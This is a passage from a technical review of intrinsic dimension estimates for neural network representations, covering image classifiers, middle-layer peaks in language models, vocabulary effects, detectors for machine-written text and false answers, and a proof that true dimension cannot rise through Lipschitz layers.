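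A rise in dimension is also an unreliable sign of overfitting. Xingjun Ma and colleagues proposed it as a sign in 2018 for networks trained on partly wrong labels. But when Ansuini and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the dimension of its last layer fell steeply and then rose slowly without any substantial overfitting.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI*, also compared trained networks, mostly within the ConvNeXt family of convolutional networks. Using the MLE with 100 neighbours, they found that lower dimension went with higher ImageNet accuracy. The relationship was weaker but still held when they pooled ConvNeXt with three other families.

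Two problems weaken this support. First, the estimated dimension fell steadily with more neighbours, without reaching a plateau, and its correlation with accuracy weakened at large neighbourhoods and could change sign. The pooled comparison used the neighbourhood size that had worked best in the first analysis. Second, the logarithm of the parameter count had a correlation of −0.76 with dimension and 0.95 with accuracy. If network size were the only link between dimension and accuracy, they would still have a correlation of about −0.72.

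*IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) tested 33 networks trained on images without category labels, some of them on images paired with text. It estimated dimension from the length of the shortest tree connecting the representations, and measured quality by training a linear classifier on the finished representations. On four image collections, networks with lower dimension tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. Networks trained on images and text deviated most from this pattern.

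They avoided TwoNN and the MLE because both assume that points scatter at random, while these training methods tend to spread representations evenly. Their example is a helix with points at equal intervals. Each point's two nearest neighbours are then almost equally far away, so the logarithm of the ratio of the two distances approaches zero and TwoNN's estimate grows without limit. The tree method correctly estimates the helix's dimension as one.

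Their justification is a bound by Konz and Mazurowski, in which error shrinks with the number of training examples $N$ like $N^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the dimension. For 1.2 million examples, this factor is 0.25 at $d=10$ and 0.50 at $d=20$. Mordacq and colleagues note that under such a bound, two networks with the same dimension can perform differently.

They also tried a more practical task, choosing among versions of one network trained with different settings. They picked the version with the lowest dimension. The table gives the resulting ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, for three training methods. RankMe is an older rule that picks the version whose representations have the highest effective rank, a linear measure similar to the participation ratio.

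| Training method | Worst version | Best version | Lowest dimension | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 37.5 | 69.1 | 65.5 | 69.1 |
| DINO | 48.4 | 69.1 | 65.5 | 63.6 |
| I-JEPA | 49.0 | 66.5 | 66.4 | 61.9 |

Picking the version with the lowest dimension avoided the very bad versions and found nearly the best one for I-JEPA. It did poorly at choosing between similar versions. Among VICReg versions that differed only in learning rate, it picked one that scored 62.3 per cent, when scores ranged from 62.2 to 66.5.

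RankMe selects for high linear dimension and does about as well, which fits a result from Yadav (2026). In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav computed the participation ratio of the last layer for 52 ImageNet classifiers. After adjusting for the number of parameters, a higher ratio went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.67 on ImageNet and 0.75 on CIFAR-10. Ansuini and colleagues found the opposite sign, but the two results are compatible. If a classifier gathers the images of $K$ categories into tight, equally spaced groups, their centres spread over $K-1$ directions and the participation ratio is $K-1$. TwoNN, given enough images per category, measures only the dimension within each group, which can be low.

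The other comparisons in Yadav's paper fit this account. Eleven networks trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 had participation ratios between 1.9 and 4.2, below the ideal value of nine, and the more accurate networks had higher ratios. Eight text classifiers with two categories had ratios between 1.3 and 4.4, above the ideal value of one, and the more accurate classifiers had lower ratios.

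Yadav also argues that the link is causal, because adding noise to a network's last hidden layer raised the participation ratio and lowered accuracy. But noise can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to dimension. In one ResNet, the ratio rose from 10 to 229 and accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points.

A low final dimension does not always indicate a good network, and this also holds for networks that predict numbers instead of categories. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that test error was low when the dimension of the outputs matched that of the target values, even if this was the maximum possible, and got worse when the dimension of the outputs fell below that of the targets.

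None of these comparisons held class separation fixed while dimension varied, and Yadav adjusted only for size. It is still unclear whether intrinsic dimension adds anything to a direct measure of class separation.

### The 2019 study against the five checks

The study's main estimates differ greatly in reliability. The early peak of 100 to 120 dimensions comes from 450 images per category, and the last-layer values of 12 to 25 come from 1,800 images.

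| Check | Early peak | Last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Enough points | Fails | Passes up to about 20 |
| Plateau over scales | Not shown | Passes for two versions of VGG-16 |
| No pairs close only in time | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Null model | Mixed: flat in an untrained VGG-16, rising in an untrained ResNet | Passes for the low value, not for the link to test error |
| Calibration | Fails | Passes up to about 20 |

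Ansuini and colleagues acknowledged limits on sample size and calibration, writing that TwoNN stays close to the truth up to about 20 dimensions and that higher values are lower bounds. The cube used earlier to illustrate edge effects shows how far below the truth the peak might be. With 450 points, a cube of about 600 dimensions would give a slope of 110. With 1,800 points, slopes of 12 and 25 correspond to cubes of about 16 and 45 dimensions, so the ranking of the networks could still be correct despite the bias if their point clouds had similar shapes.

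Cutting a set of 1,440 images of 40 objects to about 90 images hardly changed the dimension estimates for the last few layers of a VGG-16. These layers had dimensions of roughly 5 to 12, a range in which this test is informative.

Their best null model was a surrogate data set of random points from a Gaussian distribution with the same variances and correlations as the last hidden layer of VGG-16. The TwoNN estimate for these points was far higher than the 18 they found for the real layer, and it grew with the sample size. Linear correlations therefore do not explain the low value. Principal component analysis supports this, since it needed about 200 components to capture 90 per cent of the layer's variance. At least in that network, the layer's representations lie close to a curved surface of fairly low dimension.

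## Dimension peaks in language models and the choice of text

Researchers linked good performance in image classifiers to a low dimension near the output, but the best-known finding in language models is a peak in dimension in the middle layers. Cheng and colleagues found this peak in all five models they tested and argued that it marks the stage at which a model first extracts the grammar and meaning of its input. Later work has mostly found the peak too. The size of the estimates, and any comparison between kinds of text, depend heavily on which words the researchers sample.

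### The peak and its link to language

The five models were Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo, OPT and Pythia, each with 32 layers and roughly seven billion weights. The text fragments came from three collections: novels, Wikipedia, and the Pile, a mixture of web pages, code, books and other sources. Cheng and colleagues drew five separate sets of 10,000 fragments from each collection and ran GRIDE on each set, typically using the distances to the 32nd and 64th nearest neighbours.

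In four of the models the high-dimensional phase began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it ran from layer 17 to layer 23. All five also showed a second rise near the output, which was usually smaller than the first but equally high in OLMo.

In the most useful null model, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each collection before cutting it into fragments, which preserves how often each token occurs but destroys grammar and meaning. The dimension then stayed low in every layer. In saved copies of Pythia from different points in its training, the peak was absent before training and grew as training went on. The peak therefore requires both a trained model and text in its proper order.

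The comparison with shuffled text is flawed because Cheng and colleagues chose the scale separately for ordinary and shuffled text, and the two scales differ in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and collection. For Mistral on the Pile, they used the 128th and 256th neighbours for ordinary text and the 256th and 512th for shuffled text. This probably does not matter much, because they used the same scale for both kinds of text with OPT and Pythia on the novels, and the peak was still clearly higher for ordinary text.

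They also halved and doubled the scale, and the profiles hardly changed. This is weaker support than it seems, because in ten dimensions the 64th neighbour is only about 15 per cent further away than the 16th.

To find out what the peak layers do, Cheng and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the input from one layer's representations. Probes for superficial properties, such as the number of tokens in a sentence or whether it contains a particular word, became less accurate as the dimension rose. Probes that detected two swapped words, two clauses in the wrong order, or a word that did not fit the sentence reached their best accuracy, or close to it, within the peak and mostly kept it in later layers. So did classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments.

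The models also resembled each other most reliably at the peak. Cheng and colleagues took each fragment's nearest neighbour in one representation, $A$, and looked up its rank among the fragment's neighbours in another, $B$. With $N$ fragments, their measure is

$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N}\times(\text{average rank in }B).$$

For 10,000 fragments, an average rank of 500 gives $\Delta = 0.1$. Unrelated representations have an average rank of about 5,000, which gives a $\Delta$ of about 1. Between the peak layers of different models, $\Delta$ was mostly below 0.1. It was large from a model's peak layer to its first layer, so fragments that are close at the peak are often far apart at the input. $\Delta$ was also low between models at some layers outside the peak, and Cheng and colleagues concluded that a high dimension may be sufficient for such agreement but not necessary.

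Their evidence on performance is weaker. They measured each model's average surprisal, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the tokens that come next. A higher peak went with lower surprisal, but the rank correlation of −0.46 was not significant. An earlier peak also went with lower surprisal, with a correlation of 0.65 and a p-value of 0.01. The p-value was calculated as if the 15 combinations of model and collection were independent, but they involve only five models. With five independent points, even a rank correlation of 0.9 would not be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. OPT, the one model with a late peak, may account for much of the result.

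Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found that layers with a higher dimension tended to better predict people's fMRI responses to natural language. Like the probe results, this links the peak to language processing but does not show that the high dimension itself contributes to it. Cheng and colleagues suggested testing this by constraining the dimension of particular layers and seeing whether language processing suffers.

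### An earlier result that put meaning after the peak

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) had already found an early peak in dimension in transformers trained on proteins and images. They used TwoNN on 25,299 protein sequences and 90,000 photographs. In three protein models of increasing size, the dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the network, then dropped to between 5 and 7 for most of the remaining layers. In three sizes of the image generator iGPT, it peaked at 25, 28 and 32.

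They located the meaningful representations in the low-dimensional layers after the peak. They tested whether a protein's nearest neighbours were distant evolutionary relatives with a similar structure. About 80 per cent of neighbours were such relatives in the low-dimensional layers, compared with 40 per cent in the last layer. In iGPT, neighbouring photographs tended to share a category at a dimension minimum about 40 per cent of the way through the network, where the dimension was near 22 in the two larger models. In a brief check, Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion weights, had three dimension peaks, and sentences of similar sentiment were closest together at the first minimum.

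Cheng and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to method. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the representations of all tokens in a sequence, while Cheng and colleagues used only the last token. The tests of meaning also differ. A trained probe can pick out a few useful directions, but a nearest neighbour depends on every direction. Information can therefore be available to a probe at the peak but dominate the distances only later, once the model has shrunk the other directions. This would reconcile the two results, since the probes of Cheng and colleagues stayed accurate after the peak. The practical advice still conflicts, because a layer at a minimum is better for similarity search, while layers from the peak onward can be used to train a classifier.

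### Later estimates for language models

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, reported layer dimensions for six smaller models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. In all six, the dimension peaked in the middle layers.

| Model | Coordinates per layer | TwoNN peak | MLE peak | MLE, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
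| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

Mabrok considers the TwoNN values remarkably consistent across designs and sizes, but this may be partly due to the estimator, because each estimate uses only about 1,800 points. With that many points, a 30-dimensional cube would give a slope of about 19 and a 37-dimensional cube about 22, so the bias alone would more than halve the differences between models. With larger samples, Cheng and colleagues found that the peak grew with model size in the Pythia family. Valeriani and colleagues found the same for proteins and images.

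The points also fail the third check. Mabrok recorded a point at every token position in each passage, and nearby positions share most of their preceding text. Some points may therefore be close together only because their tokens are close in the passage, as happens with successive values in a climate record.

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, studied 28 models on multiple-choice questions, using the representation of the last token before the answer. They analysed the output of each layer's feed-forward block separately from the running total to which every layer adds. The dimension of the block outputs had the familiar peak, while that of the running total changed more smoothly, so the "dimension of a layer" may refer to different quantities in different papers. Cheng and colleagues used the running total. The peak in the block outputs appeared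 only on tasks where a model did clearly better than the baseline. Accuracy tended to rise just after the peak, but the researchers describe this link only as a correlation.

They then tested whether a low dimension in the last layer identifies the more accurate model, as it had among image classifiers. In the Llama family, the correlation was negative on several sets of questions but varied greatly in strength. They call the last-layer dimension a "very weak" stand-in for performance. Among models that did better than the baseline, the correlation disappeared. When a comparison includes models that cannot do the task, the correlation mostly reflects the difference between working and failing models, so it is little help in ranking the working ones.

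The peak does not always appear, either. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found that the dimension decreases in the middle layers. They worked mainly with Qwen3 models, which have a peak in the middle layers in other experiments. But they built their point cloud from the successive steps of the model's own answers to school mathematics problems, whereas Cheng and colleagues used the last tokens of unrelated fragments. Successive steps are ordered in time, so here too some points may be close together only because they come from nearby steps.

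Zhang and colleagues interpret the low dimension in the middle layers as a sign of abstraction, while Cheng and colleagues interpret a high dimension there the same way. Both groups have evidence of abstraction that does not rely on dimension. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to recognise patterns such as A-B-B-A in sequences made from one set of words, then tested it on sequences of entirely different words. The probe worked best in the middle layers. This supports the claim that abstraction happens there, but a rise or fall in dimension does not identify it.

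### Nouns, prepositions and the size of the vocabulary

In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) isolated one property of the text that affects the profile: how many different words the text fragments end with.

The researchers first took 10,000 Wikipedia passages ending in nouns and another 10,000 ending in prepositions, and estimated the dimension of the final token's representations in Qwen3-8B for each group. Nouns had a much higher dimension in nearly every layer, but the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. When the researchers used 25 different words of each kind, with 400 passages per word and similar word frequencies, prepositions had the higher dimension. The first result therefore does not show that nouns have richer meanings.

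For the main experiment, they held the sample at $N=10{,}000$ passages and varied only the number of different nouns, $n$, over eleven levels from 1 to 10,000. Each passage had three full sentences and a fourth that stopped at the chosen noun. Passages with the same noun still differed from one another. At each level they drew four independent samples and ran GRIDE at six scales from $k=16$ to $k=512$. Their $k$ is the rank of the farther of the two neighbours that GRIDE compares, so their $k=64$ is the scale that Cheng and colleagues call 32.

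At every scale, the estimated dimension was low when there were few different nouns, and adding more nouns lowered it further. When there were many, the estimate was high and rose with the number of nouns until it levelled off. At one vocabulary level in between, the estimate was close to the low estimates in the early layers and joined the high ones by the last layers.

The explanation comes from counting neighbours. A model gives the same word somewhat different representations in different passages, but these usually lie closer to each other than to those of other words. Each noun therefore forms its own cluster, containing

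$$m=\frac{N}{n}$$

points. A point has at most $m-1$ neighbours that end in the same noun. If $k<m$, both neighbours that GRIDE compares can come from the point's own cluster, and the estimate describes how the representation of one word varies with context. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime. If $k/2\ge m$, both neighbours must belong to other nouns, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged. This is the global regime. The change begins when the farther neighbour first has to leave the cluster, at $k=m$, which gives

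$$n=\frac{N}{k}.$$

For example, with $k=128$ the change begins at $10{,}000/128$, or about 78 nouns, and is complete at about 156, when the nearer neighbour must also lie outside the cluster. With 50 nouns there are 200 passages per noun, so all 128 neighbours can share a noun. With 500 nouns there are only 20 passages per noun, so at most 19 neighbours can share the noun and at least 109 of the 128, or 85 per cent, must end in a different one.

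The same arithmetic explains the comparison of nouns with prepositions, which also used $k=128$. The roughly 43 prepositions averaged about 230 passages each, so most of their estimates were local. The more than 2,600 nouns averaged fewer than four passages each, so nearly all of their estimates were global. This comparison therefore compared variation within single prepositions with the arrangement of thousands of nouns. A second comparison used 25 words of each kind, and both estimates were local. Prepositions may have had higher estimates because their representations depend more on the surrounding text.

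The formula has no adjustable constant, so the experiment could easily have contradicted it. At each scale, exactly one of the eleven vocabulary levels should fall within the transition.

| Scale $k$ | Predicted start, $N/k$ nouns | Tested level in the transition | Passages per noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 625 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 32 | 313 | 500 | 20 |
| 64 | 156 | 250 | 40 |
| 128 | 78 | 100 | 100 |
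| 256 | 39 | 50 | 200 |
| 512 | 20 | 25 | 400 |

Osman and colleagues found that the change occurred where the formula predicts at all six scales. When they plotted the estimated dimension against $k/m$ instead of $k$, the six curves nearly coincided, with more scatter in the last layer. The change occurred at the predicted point in seven more models: Llama 3, Mistral, DeepSeek and four sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion weights. It also occurred when they used the MLE instead of GRIDE, and when they used a mixture of verbs, adjectives and other words instead of nouns.

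They also checked the assumption about clusters by counting how many of each point's nearest $m-1$ neighbours shared its noun. The fraction was close to one in the early and middle layers. In the last layers it fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 when the vocabulary was large, which is still far above chance.

Osman and colleagues conjecture that the estimate falls as nouns are added in the local regime because each noun's cluster then has fewer points, which reflect fewer of the ways in which the word's representation varies. The edge effect would also make the estimate fall. At $k=16$, a neighbourhood covers 4 per cent of a noun's cluster when there are 25 nouns, and 80 per cent when there are 500. If each cluster were a 20-dimensional cube, the slope of the pair count would fall from about 11 with 25 nouns to below 4 with 500, even though the true dimension would still be 20.

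The clusters also explain a sharp second peak near the output, which Osman and colleagues consider an artefact of the transition. When the nearer neighbour belongs to the same noun and the farther one does not, the gap between clusters makes the ratio of their distances large and the estimate low. In the last layers the clusters begin to mix, the gap closes and the estimate jumps.

### What survives of the published profiles

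The peak in the middle layers passes this test. Osman and colleagues found it in both regimes, at every scale and with almost every vocabulary, so it does not depend on how many different words a sample contains. They suggest that models arrange representations similarly within one word's cluster and across many words.

The second peak that Cheng and colleagues saw near the output is less secure. Their fragments ended at the twentieth token, whatever it was, so the last tokens had the uneven frequencies of ordinary text. They used 10,000 fragments and neighbours up to the 64th, so if a token makes up more than about 0.64 per cent of the text, the fragments ending in it can have only each other as neighbours. The word "the" makes up about 5 per cent of English text and would end some 500 fragments, while a rare word would end only one or two. A single published estimate therefore mixes neighbourhoods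 that share a last token with neighbourhoods that don't, and the mixture can shift in the last layers as clusters dissolve. This might produce a late peak, although nobody has checked whether it explains the tall one in OLMo, which was not among the eight models.

Shuffling preserves the frequency of every token, so a difference in vocabulary cannot explain the low dimension of shuffled text. Comparisons between collections do not control for vocabulary in this way. Cheng and colleagues found lower dimensions for the novels than for Wikipedia or the Pile and suggested that novels were less typical of the models' training data. The novels were also entirely in lower case, which reduces the number of distinct tokens, and a smaller vocabulary might lower the estimate by itself.

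The multiple-choice study is an extreme case. If every prompt follows one template, the last token is probably the same in all of them, and the estimate is wholly local. The study's estimates, which mostly lay between 5 and 37, should not be compared with those from running text.

Osman and colleagues recommend checking that two samples fall in the same regime before comparing them. Their evidence comes only from English Wikipedia, and they note that other properties could also form clusters. Passages on one technical subject, for example, might lie close together even if their last words differ. The tightness of such a cluster is harder to measure than the number of words.

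### Detecting machine-written text

Some researchers use these estimates to sort texts. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, ran each text of about 300 tokens through RoBERTa, an older language model, and treated the result as a separate cloud with one point per token. They computed each cloud's PH dimension from the length of the shortest tree connecting its points.

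The estimated dimension of human English texts averaged between 9.2 and 9.6 across encyclopedia articles, stories and answers to questions. Machine-written texts averaged about 8. These averages correspond to tree-length slopes of 0.895 and 0.875, so the detector relies on a difference of 0.02 in a slope fitted to a few hundred points. Birdal and colleagues' original procedure was too unstable for such small clouds. Its results varied by up to 35 per cent between runs and were occasionally negative. Tulchinskii and colleagues stabilised it by taking the median over several subsets of each size and repeating the calculation three times.

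The score is useful for detecting generated text. At a threshold that misclassifies 1 per cent of human-written texts, it detected 40 per cent of texts by GPT-3.5, compared with 30 per cent for OpenAI's detector and 7 per cent for GPTZero, a commercial detector. After a program paraphrased the texts, the score detected 41 per cent and OpenAI's detector 16 per cent. The MLE detected 47 per cent of the original texts but only 33 per cent of the paraphrased ones.

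The detector's errors suggest that its score responds to the variety of the wording, which often differs between people and machines but does not identify the author. Machine text scores higher than human text when the model runs at a high temperature, a setting that makes it choose unlikely words more often. Human passages full of addresses and place names score low. At a more lenient threshold, the detector wrongly flagged 26 per cent of English essays by non-native speakers, about half the rate of the two rival detectors, and under 1 per cent of essays by native speakers. After GPT-4 polished the non-native essays, the share flagged fell to 7.7 per cent.

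A later test on Hindi gave less support to the idea that human text has a constant dimension. *Counter Turing Test (CT^2)* (2024) found a PH dimension of 6 to 7 for human Hindi texts, against about 9 for most European languages in the original study. A threshold chosen for English would label most of those Hindi texts machine-written. Tulchinskii and colleagues had already found about 7 for Chinese and Japanese and warned that they had not tested less widely used languages. The detector must therefore be recalibrated for each language and for each model that supplies the points, because the values also depend on the model.

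A dimension estimate means little without a description of the point cloud, as results on random text show. Tulchinskii and colleagues found that texts made of random tokens had the highest dimension of all. Their points were the tokens of a single text, and unrelated words scatter widely. Cheng and colleagues found that shuffled text had a low dimension, but their points were the last tokens of thousands of texts. A model that can make no sense of the preceding words probably represents little beyond the last token itself.

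### Detecting false answers

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, looked for a score that separates true answers from false ones. They used Llama 2 to generate 2,000 answers for each of four sets of questions, then used the MLE to estimate the dimension at each answer's last-token representation. They expected false answers to have a higher dimension because they mix the human wording of the question with a continuation that departs from natural language.

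The result supported them. They measured success by the chance that the score ranks a random false answer above a random true one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over the four sets, the plain MLE reached 0.74 with the smaller Llama 2 model, and a version corrected for uneven density reached 0.75. Semantic entropy, a measure of how much the model's answers vary in meaning over ten tries at the same question, reached 0.69. With the larger model the gap was smaller, 0.76 against 0.74. When the prompt included five worked examples, semantic entropy was slightly ahead on one set.

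An answer counted as true if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, so a correct answer phrased differently could count as false. Some of the score's success may therefore come from detecting unusual phrasing. Joshi and colleagues later found a weak link between dimension and accuracy when comparing whole models. Dimension could still track accuracy among one model's answers, but the finding does rule out treating low dimension as a general sign of correctness.

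Separately, the score may not measure a dimension. Yin and colleagues used 500 neighbours from a set of 2,000, so each "local" estimate covered a quarter of the data. Over such a range, the MLE also depends on where a point lies relative to the rest. For example, if 500 answers are spaced evenly along a straight line, and one more answer lies further along the same line, between 9 and 10 units from all of them, the dimension is one. But the distances from the isolated answer are nearly equal, so the average of $\log(T_{500}/T_j)$ is about 0.052 and the MLE for that answer is about 19.

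Such a score could still help to find false answers, if false answers tend to be isolated. A dimension score can likewise separate many human texts from machine-written ones, even though a text's finite set of tokens strictly has dimension zero whoever wrote it. A detector needs only a number that differs reliably between the groups, which a test on labelled examples can establish. The test cannot show that the number counts independent directions, or that the difference will persist with another language, model or sample size.

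## A 2026 proof that true dimension cannot rise through the layers

Researchers who estimate dimension layer by layer in image classifiers and language models usually find that the estimates rise in the early layers. In a paper for AISTATS 2026, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, Schulte and Rügamer proved that true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. They concluded that the published layer-by-layer estimates are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension. The proof is sound for the networks it covers, but it does not support a conclusion that strong.

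### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

A map $f$ is Lipschitz if it never stretches the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor $L$:

$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert .$$

Tripling every coordinate is Lipschitz with $L=3$, but taking a square root is not Lipschitz. It stretches the gap between 0 and 0.0001 by a factor of 100, and the factor grows without limit as the gap shrinks.

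The proof compares how much data lies near a point before and after a layer. Let $x$ be a point where the data have pointwise dimension $d$, so that the probability of finding a data point within a small distance $\rho$ is roughly $\rho^d$. The layer moves $x$ to $y$. Every point within $\rho$ of $x$ lands within $L\rho$ of $y$, so the larger ball around $y$ holds at least as much probability:

$$\nu(B(y,L\rho))\;\ge\;\mu(B(x,\rho))\;\approx\;\rho^{d}.$$

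Here $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the distributions of the data before and after the layer. Now take logarithms and divide by $\log(L\rho)$, which is negative for small $\rho$ and therefore reverses the inequality:

$$\frac{\log \nu(B(y,L\rho))}{\log(L\rho)}\;\le\;\frac{d\log\rho}{\log\rho+\log L}.$$

As $\rho$ shrinks, the constant $\log L$ becomes negligible and the right-hand side approaches $d$. The left-hand side approaches the dimension at $y$, so that dimension cannot exceed $d$. A network applies its layers one after another, so true dimension cannot rise between input and output.

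The right-hand side can approach $d$ very slowly. With $d=10$ and $L=1{,}000$, it is 20 at $\rho=10^{-6}$ and still 11 at $\rho=10^{-30}$. The theorem therefore allows a large rise at any distance that a real sample covers.

### Which networks the theorem covers

Most parts of a network are Lipschitz once training has fixed the weights. Schulte and Rügamer list linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, pooling, normalization and the additions in skip connections. Continuous maps that are not Lipschitz can raise dimension. For example, a random walk with ever finer steps maps time, which has dimension one, to a path of dimension two, because the distance covered grows like the square root of the time.

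Self-attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, is not Lipschitz for inputs of unlimited size. It multiplies its inputs together, so the stretching factor grows with them, much as the slope of $x^2$ grows with $x$. But pixel values and token vectors are bounded, and for bounded inputs there is a finite $L$. Some networks also contain hard switches, which send each input to a few of several sub-networks, so two nearly identical inputs can end up far apart. Such a switch divides the inputs into a finite number of regions, and if the map is Lipschitz within each region, the dimension there still cannot rise.

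The result also holds if the data lie on several separate surfaces, as photographs of different categories may. Pointwise dimension is local, so the proof applies to each surface, and the Hausdorff dimension of the whole equals that of the highest-dimensional surface. When Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension of individual ImageNet categories in a 34-layer ResNet, the estimates still rose.

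The theorem allows the true dimension to fall, but an estimate can fall even when the true dimension does not. If a layer also never shrinks distances by more than some fixed factor, the dimension stays the same. Squeezing the data to a thousandth of its length in one direction therefore does not lower the dimension, though a neighbour-based estimator may no longer detect that direction.

The theorem applies to everything a layer passes on, but transformer studies usually analyse the vector of a single token. A vision transformer, for example, adds an extra token to those for the image patches and uses its final vector for classification. That token starts out identical for every image, so its cloud is a single point of dimension zero. After one layer it depends on the image, and the dimension of its cloud can truly rise. The same applies to the last token of a text, since its initial vector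 is the same for all prompts that end in "the". The theorem still caps the dimension of any single token's cloud at that of the whole input, but a rise between layers does not contradict it. Such a rise does contradict the theorem in the convolutional networks that Ansuini and colleagues studied, because they used all of a layer's activations.

### Language models have dimension zero

Schulte and Rügamer also proved that the true dimension of a language model's representations is zero in every layer. A vocabulary is finite, so all possible prompts of finite length can be put in a numbered list. A layer turns each prompt and position into one point, so its possible representations can be listed too, and any such list of points has Hausdorff dimension zero.

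The pointwise dimension is zero too. Each representation that can occur has some probability $c > 0$, so every ball around it, however small, has probability at least $c$. The ratio $\log c/\log r$ goes to zero as the radius $r$ shrinks.

Measurements cannot get close to this limit. If a text fragment has probability $10^{-30}$, the ratio is 10 at $r=0.001$ and does not fall below one until $r$ is smaller than $10^{-30}$. The numbers inside a language model typically have seven significant digits or fewer. The true dimension is zero, but it is zero for ordinary text, shuffled text and random tokens, so it cannot explain why their estimates differ.

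Schulte and Rügamer hold that the argument does not carry over to images, because one can blend smoothly from one photograph to another, whereas nothing meaningful lies between two words. They regard the rounding of colours in a digital file as a technical approximation. But a standard image file allows only 256 levels for each colour value, so the number of possible inputs is finite and their strict dimension is also zero. Images have a positive dimension only if one treats them as samples from a continuous world. That idealization is reasonable, but the resulting dimension is not a property of the files the network receives.

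### What moves the estimates

Schulte and Rügamer repeated the standard measurements to find out what the estimators respond to. For image networks, they ran TwoNN on photographs from the seven largest ImageNet categories. For language models, they took 10,000 prompts from a collection of Wikipedia articles and recorded the last token's representation in each layer of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Pythia. They then ran GRIDE on these representations at six scales, from the first and second neighbours up to the 32nd and 64th. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models.

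The distances between neighbours grew as well, and in the early layers the distance to the nearest neighbour grew by about as much as the distance to the 64th. Adding the same amount to two distances brings their ratio closer to one. If the 32nd neighbour is at distance 10 and the 64th at 10.7, the ratio is 1.07, which gives an estimate of about ten dimensions. If both distances grow by 10, the ratio becomes 1.035, which gives an estimate of about twenty. In later layers the more distant neighbours moved away slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

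Schulte and Rügamer then looked for the cause of this growth.

- **Number of coordinates.** Points drift apart in spaces with many coordinates, but the language models have 4,096 coordinates in every layer. In the image networks the number does change, but its profile looks quite different from that of the estimates.
- **Cosine similarity.** Representations of different prompts might turn towards right angles with depth. In fact the average cosine similarity hardly changed across layers. It stayed near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia.
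- **Length.** The distance of the representations from the origin grew with depth in the language models and closely followed the neighbour distances.

Greater length alone cannot explain the rise in the estimates. Multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves their ratios, and so the estimates, unchanged. In the image networks, the representations also tended to get shorter with depth, while the estimates still rose in the early layers. The expansion must be greater in some directions than in others.

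Schulte and Rügamer measured this with the entropy of the variance spectrum. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal axis, the entropy is

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i .$$

Like the participation ratio, $e^S$ works as a count of the straight directions that share the variance. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, $e^S$ is 2.4 and the participation ratio is 2. In the language models, the entropy rose and fell across the layers in much the same pattern as the GRIDE estimates, and the two were also closely related in convolutional networks and vision transformers. Schulte and Rügamer therefore propose reading the estimates as a sign of how the variance is spread over straight directions. The match is in the shape of the two profiles, which they judged from plots.

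Spread over linear directions and estimated dimension often rise and fall together in trained networks, but neither determines the other. The Gaussian surrogate that Ansuini and colleagues made for VGG-16 had the same entropy as the real layer by construction, but its estimated dimension was far higher. They also counted how many principal components it takes to capture 90 per cent of the variance in each layer. In VGG-16, the profile of this count across layers was much the same before and after training, but the TwoNN profile changed.

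### From "not the true dimension" to "not indicative"

Estimates can be used to compare layers only if their bias is consistent. Schulte and Rügamer point out that the estimates rise where the true dimension cannot, so the bias is inconsistent and the estimates do not rank the layers correctly. For convolutional networks, this conclusion follows from the theorem. But an estimate can be wrong about the dimension in the limit of small distances and still be right about the data at the distances the sample covers.

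For example, 1,000 points could be scattered evenly over a strip of length 1 and width 0.0001. Neighbours are about 0.001 apart along the strip, ten times its width, so they lie almost in a straight line. If each layer of a network makes the strip ten times wider, until it is a square, then every layer is Lipschitz with $L=10$ and the true dimension is two throughout. The table lists dimension estimates, calculated as before from the slope of the pair count at the distance within which a point has one neighbour on average.

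| Width of the strip | Estimated dimension | True dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 |

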